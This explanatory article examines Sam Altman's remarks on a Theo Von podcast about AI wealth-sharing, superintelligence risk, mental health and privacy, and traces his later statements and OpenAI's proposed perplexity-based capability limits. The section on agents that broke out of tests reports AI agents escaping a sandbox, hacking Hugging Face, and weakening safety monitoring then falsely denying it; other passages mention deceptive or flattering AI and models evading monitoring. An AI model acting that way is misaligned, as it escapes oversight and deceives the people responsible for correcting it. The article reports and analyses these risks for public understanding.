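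### Two guesses about who gets rich

Von asked how most people would get by if a few companies owned the AI. Altman said nobody knew, including him, then offered two guesses. In the first, everyone gets a very powerful model such as "GPT-7" for free and uses it to earn more, so it doesn't matter much who owns the computers. In the second, the most valuable thing AI does is develop new medicines, energy sources and spaceships. Most of the money then goes to the owners of the computers, and Altman volunteered that this meant companies like his. He thought society would "very quickly" demand a new way to share the money.

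Altman told Cowen that a version of the first guess was his "most likely story". But he also said that scientific discoveries would eventually make OpenAI the most money, which sounds much more like the second guess. Both guesses could be right if ordinary people got somewhat richer while the owners got enormously richer.

The evidence for each guess is weak so far. Americans filed 5.7 million applications to start businesses in 2025, the most in the two decades that the Census Bureau has counted them, according to Fore. That fits the first guess, although many applications never become real businesses. The share of US income that goes to workers has fallen, which fits the second guess, but the decline began around 2000, two decades before ChatGPT, and economists still disagree about its causes.

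### Universal basic wealth

For the second case, Altman proposed what he called universal basic wealth, in which everyone would own a share of what AI creates and benefit as it becomes more valuable. He preferred this to universal basic income, in which the government sends everyone regular payments, though he still somewhat liked that idea. He thought that living on payments while AI did everything would feel bad and probably be bad for people, because they need a say in where things go.

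He illustrated this with what he called a crazy idea, in which the world's AI systems produce 20 quintillion tokens a year, a number he said he was making up. Companies would sell 12 quintillion in the usual way, and the world's 8 billion people would split the other 8 quintillion equally. Altman said everyone would get 1 trillion, which they could use, sell or pool for something like an art project.

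He was off by a factor of a thousand:

8,000,000,000,000,000,000 tokens ÷ 8,000,000,000 people = 1,000,000,000 tokens each

That is 1 billion tokens a year, or about 2.7 million a day. Giving everyone a trillion would take 8 sextillion tokens, 400 times as many as Altman imagined the world producing. If a million tokens sold for $1, a billion would be worth $1,000 a year and a trillion $1 million.

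A billion tokens is far more text than anyone could read, but agents use them up quickly. Latent Space's testers used 20 billion or more on GPT-6 Astra, which would be at least 20 years of one person's allowance.

The arithmetic is easy to fix, but the plan has deeper problems. People who needed money for rent would sell their tokens immediately, so for them the scheme would amount to the regular payment Altman wanted to avoid. If billions of people sold at once, the price would fall. An annual allowance also gives people no vote in how a company runs its AI and no claim on its profits, so ordinary shares would come closer to the ownership Altman said he wanted. Some authority would also have to make AI companies around the world give up 40% of their output, and Altman didn't explain how.

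Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, also doubts that payments can make up for lost work, but he would rather protect employment than hand out wealth. According to Irwin and Brown, he wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in areas such as caregiving, education and public services. He argues that workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers have to compete for them. A yearly allowance of tokens would give workers that bargaining power only if it was worth enough to let them turn down a bad job.

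## Altman's fears about AI and superintelligence

When Von asked what he feared about AI, Altman named feeling useless next to GPT-5 and the harm AI might do to users' mental health, neither of which has much to do with superintelligence.

Von brought up Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI and who now warns about its dangers. According to Von, Bengio had said that some AIs deceive people, flatter users instead of giving them the facts, and develop languages that people can't read. Von asked how OpenAI deals with such behavior.

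Altman didn't answer that question. He said on This Past Weekend that scientists sometimes look at their creation and ask, "what have we done?" His example was the Trinity test of July 1945, when Manhattan Project scientists watched the first atomic bomb explode. He said people working on AI have that feeling "in a very deep way". He expected AI to be great but said there were "clearly real risks", without naming any. Moments later he offered a "less dramatic" comparison, the transistor, which ended up inside almost every modern device.

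A worry specific to superintelligence is what researchers call loss of control: it might pursue goals its makers never intended and be clever enough to stop them from correcting it. The Trinity comparison conveys how much is at stake but leaves out this risk, because a bomb goes off only when somebody detonates it. The transistor comparison leaves it out too, since a transistor does nothing by itself. Altman came closest to discussing loss of control when he wondered about a time when AI is "a million times smarter than us" and answered, "Who knows?"

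### The missing risk

Altman had been warning about superintelligence for years. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month, he wrote *Governance of superintelligence* with his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They expected superintelligence to be more powerful than any earlier technology. AI Business covered the piece under the headline *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*, so the nuclear comparison wasn't new to him.

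Altman was much more specific at a Federal Reserve conference on 22 July 2025, the day before the episode came out, where he described three frightening possibilities. An enemy might get superintelligence first and use it to attack, perhaps with a bioweapon. An AI might refuse to let people switch it off. Or people might come to rely on AI so heavily that it ended up running the world without anyone deciding that it should.

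That makes it hard to accept Altman's remark to Von that he felt he should be able to say more about the risks, but that "in truth" all anyone knew was that AI would reshape history. Within about a month, he said much more about the risks to an audience of bankers.

Altman may have had innocent reasons for not discussing extinction. Von had asked for "one of your fears" rather than the greatest danger, and Von's own worries were mostly about work and purpose, so Altman may have followed his lead. Altman may also have thought that talk of extinction would upset listeners without giving them anything to do about it. Still, Bengio's warnings gave him an easy chance to bring it up, and his fuller answer would have taken about a minute.

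The omission matters because much of Altman's optimism depended on what he left out. He described a future computer that asks what you want, and "you say whatever you want it happens". People would stay in charge in that future only if an AI far smarter than they are kept doing what they asked. Altman gave Von no reason to expect this, and Von didn't ask for one.

### Agents that broke out of tests

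In 2026 OpenAI ran into the behaviour Bengio had warned about. A swarm of its agents went rogue during testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Allen (2026) reported in *Axios interview*. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its sandbox, a closed-off computer system meant to contain it. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

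OpenAI has published accounts of other cases. In one, an agent weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it, ABC News reported in October. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release that month, because the model fell short in tests of alignment, or how well an AI's behaviour matches what people intend. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, counts at least 80 incidents and wants a court to make OpenAI keep its agents inside their test environments, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

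These incidents show that OpenAI couldn't reliably contain agents much weaker than the superintelligence it hopes to build. They don't prove that the agents were seeking power, since an agent may break out of a sandbox simply because that is the quickest way to finish its task. People also found out and stepped in, which they could no longer do after a real loss of control.

### What Altman said next

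OpenAI's tone had started to change by November 2025, when it described the risks of superintelligence as "potentially catastrophic", a phrase that Outlook Business put in its headline. Altman's April 2026 essay, *Our principles*, was calmer. He worried mainly that a few companies would control superintelligence and hold most of the power. He wrote that the behaviour of AI would become "increasingly difficult to predict", but he also said OpenAI's earlier worry about releasing GPT-2, an early model, had been misplaced.

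In August 2026, Altman complained that other people were making AI sound frightening. According to Windows Central, he said many of the people building it had gone around claiming "there's a 25% chance we're going to destroy the world" and that they would race ahead anyway. He thought the field had done a poor job of explaining the technology's benefits.

About a week later, in an interview with Allen on 2 September, he sounded alarmed himself. He said "We are just sailing in unknown waters" and that he expected progress on safety to set the pace of OpenAI's releases from then on. But he also said that he didn't want to "go too doomer" and that everything had gone "quite well so far".

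Altman went further in an interview on 11 September, described in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026). He said that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would stand up to his investors if he had to pause or stop AI development. He also called OpenAI's planned stock market listing "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and said it wouldn't happen before 2027. The delay makes his warnings more credible because it is expensive.

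A few days later, Altman gave the answer he hadn't given Von. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) quotes a post in which he described "two ways AI progress could go very badly": people could lose control of AI, or one person, company or country could use it to gain enormous power. He wrote that avoiding both would require a "narrow middle path".

Altman had raised the second danger on the podcast. He told Von that ChatGPT probably had a big influence on what hundreds of millions of people believed, and that OpenAI "totally could" make it favour one political candidate, but didn't. He wanted the public to hold the company to a very high standard. In September 2026 he warned that it could be "extremely dystopian" if one company used a very powerful AI to press its worldview on everyone else.

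By November, Altman was saying that people could hand control to AI deliberately as well as lose it by accident. According to EconoTimes, he told the *New York Times* that people in Silicon Valley increasingly discuss or even advocate handing over control, which he and Brockman consider a "terrible idea". The two men disagree about how large the risks are and how to prevent them.

This is awkward for Altman's plan to let an AI run OpenAI, because the AI would be making decisions at a company that builds superintelligence. A human board with the power to dismiss the AI would be a safeguard only if the board understood what the AI was doing and could enforce the dismissal.

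### A limit on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

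A limit needs a measurement, and they suggested perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the *N* tokens that actually came next, then:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*N*), where *n* = *N*

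If a model gives the two tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16. The square root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that companies agree not to go below. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, instead.

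Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The first is that loss reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. This omission can matter a lot. In Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's older models, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, the more capable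 model.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while it remains just as capable. If the rules restricted only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

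How much the first problem would weaken a limit depends on how quickly models improve without better pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this for models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their capability rose about 52% as fast as that of the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a limit would slow progress by roughly half at most. The effect could be smaller, because companies facing a limit would work harder on everything it didn't cover.

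So the limit would probably slow AI down without stopping it, which may be enough if the aim is to give safety research more time. Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two measures are closer to what people fear, though a model that can evade monitoring may also be able to hide that ability.

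OpenAI's proposal has a more basic gap. Constantin pointed out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. Anthropic made smaller but more definite commitments the same day. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Amodei had previously called for a 60-day wait.

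Altman has changed his public position considerably since the podcast, where he described no finish line for AI. He now talks explicitly about loss of control, says he would stop if he had to, and wants limits on the technology. But he and Brockman still call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and he still thinks power should be widely shared.

His view of competition has also stayed much the same. He told Von that ambition and competition can blind well-meaning people, and added, "I include us in this." OpenAI now argues that companies need shared rules because a cautious company would otherwise fall behind. That is a good reason to want an agreement, but every company can also use it as an excuse to keep going until there is one.

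### Mental health and short videos

Altman told Von he felt sure AI would harm some users' mental health, and hoped OpenAI could learn to reduce the harm quickly. Five weeks after the episode, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, saying ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. Seven more lawsuits over suicides and delusions followed in November 2025.

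In mid-October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and would relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions. About two weeks later the company estimated that, in a typical week, 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively. The figures show how many vulnerable people a small flaw in ChatGPT's behaviour could affect, but they don't measure the harm it causes, because many of these people would have been unwell without it.

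Altman also worried that short-video feeds were "probably messing with kids' brain development in a super deep way". Ten weeks after the episode, OpenAI launched the Sora app, which let people scroll through short videos made by AI. Altman acknowledged at the launch that such a service could become addictive, and he promised to discontinue it if it didn't improve most users' lives and OpenAI couldn't fix it. The company announced in March 2026 that it would close the app. The closure isn't evidence for or against his claim about children's brains, but the launch suggests that his fear had little influence on what OpenAI chose to build.

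### Privacy and surveillance

Altman warned Von that a court could force OpenAI to hand over people's most sensitive conversations. Four months later, in November 2025, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to the *New York Times* and other publishers suing it for copyright infringement. A second judge upheld the order in January 2026. In February 2026, another federal judge ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't cover a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude about his case.

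Altman was right about the danger, and these rulings did not give users the protection he wanted. He also had a business reason for wanting it. The copyright case was already under way when he spoke to Von, and a legal privilege for chats would have made it easier for OpenAI to refuse demands for them.

Altman expected governments to increase surveillance to make sure people weren't using AI to make bombs or bioweapons. He was willing to give up some privacy for safety, but he said governments have historically taken "that way too far".

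In February 2026, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which refused to lift its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI quickly signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. After heavy criticism, Altman said OpenAI would amend the agreement to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. He had told Von that governments would want to watch people because those people had AI. This dispute was about a slightly different problem, what the government itself could do with AI, and OpenAI had to decide which uses to allow.

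### A vote on AI

Altman predicted that people's votes on AI would depend on whether they used ChatGPT. Von thought most people would vote to stop it or at least "take the wheels off of it for a month". Nobody has held such a vote, but OpenAI temporarily paused its own most capable models in September 2026. Even a poll that compared ChatGPT users with non-users should be interpreted carefully, because people who already like AI are more likely to use it.
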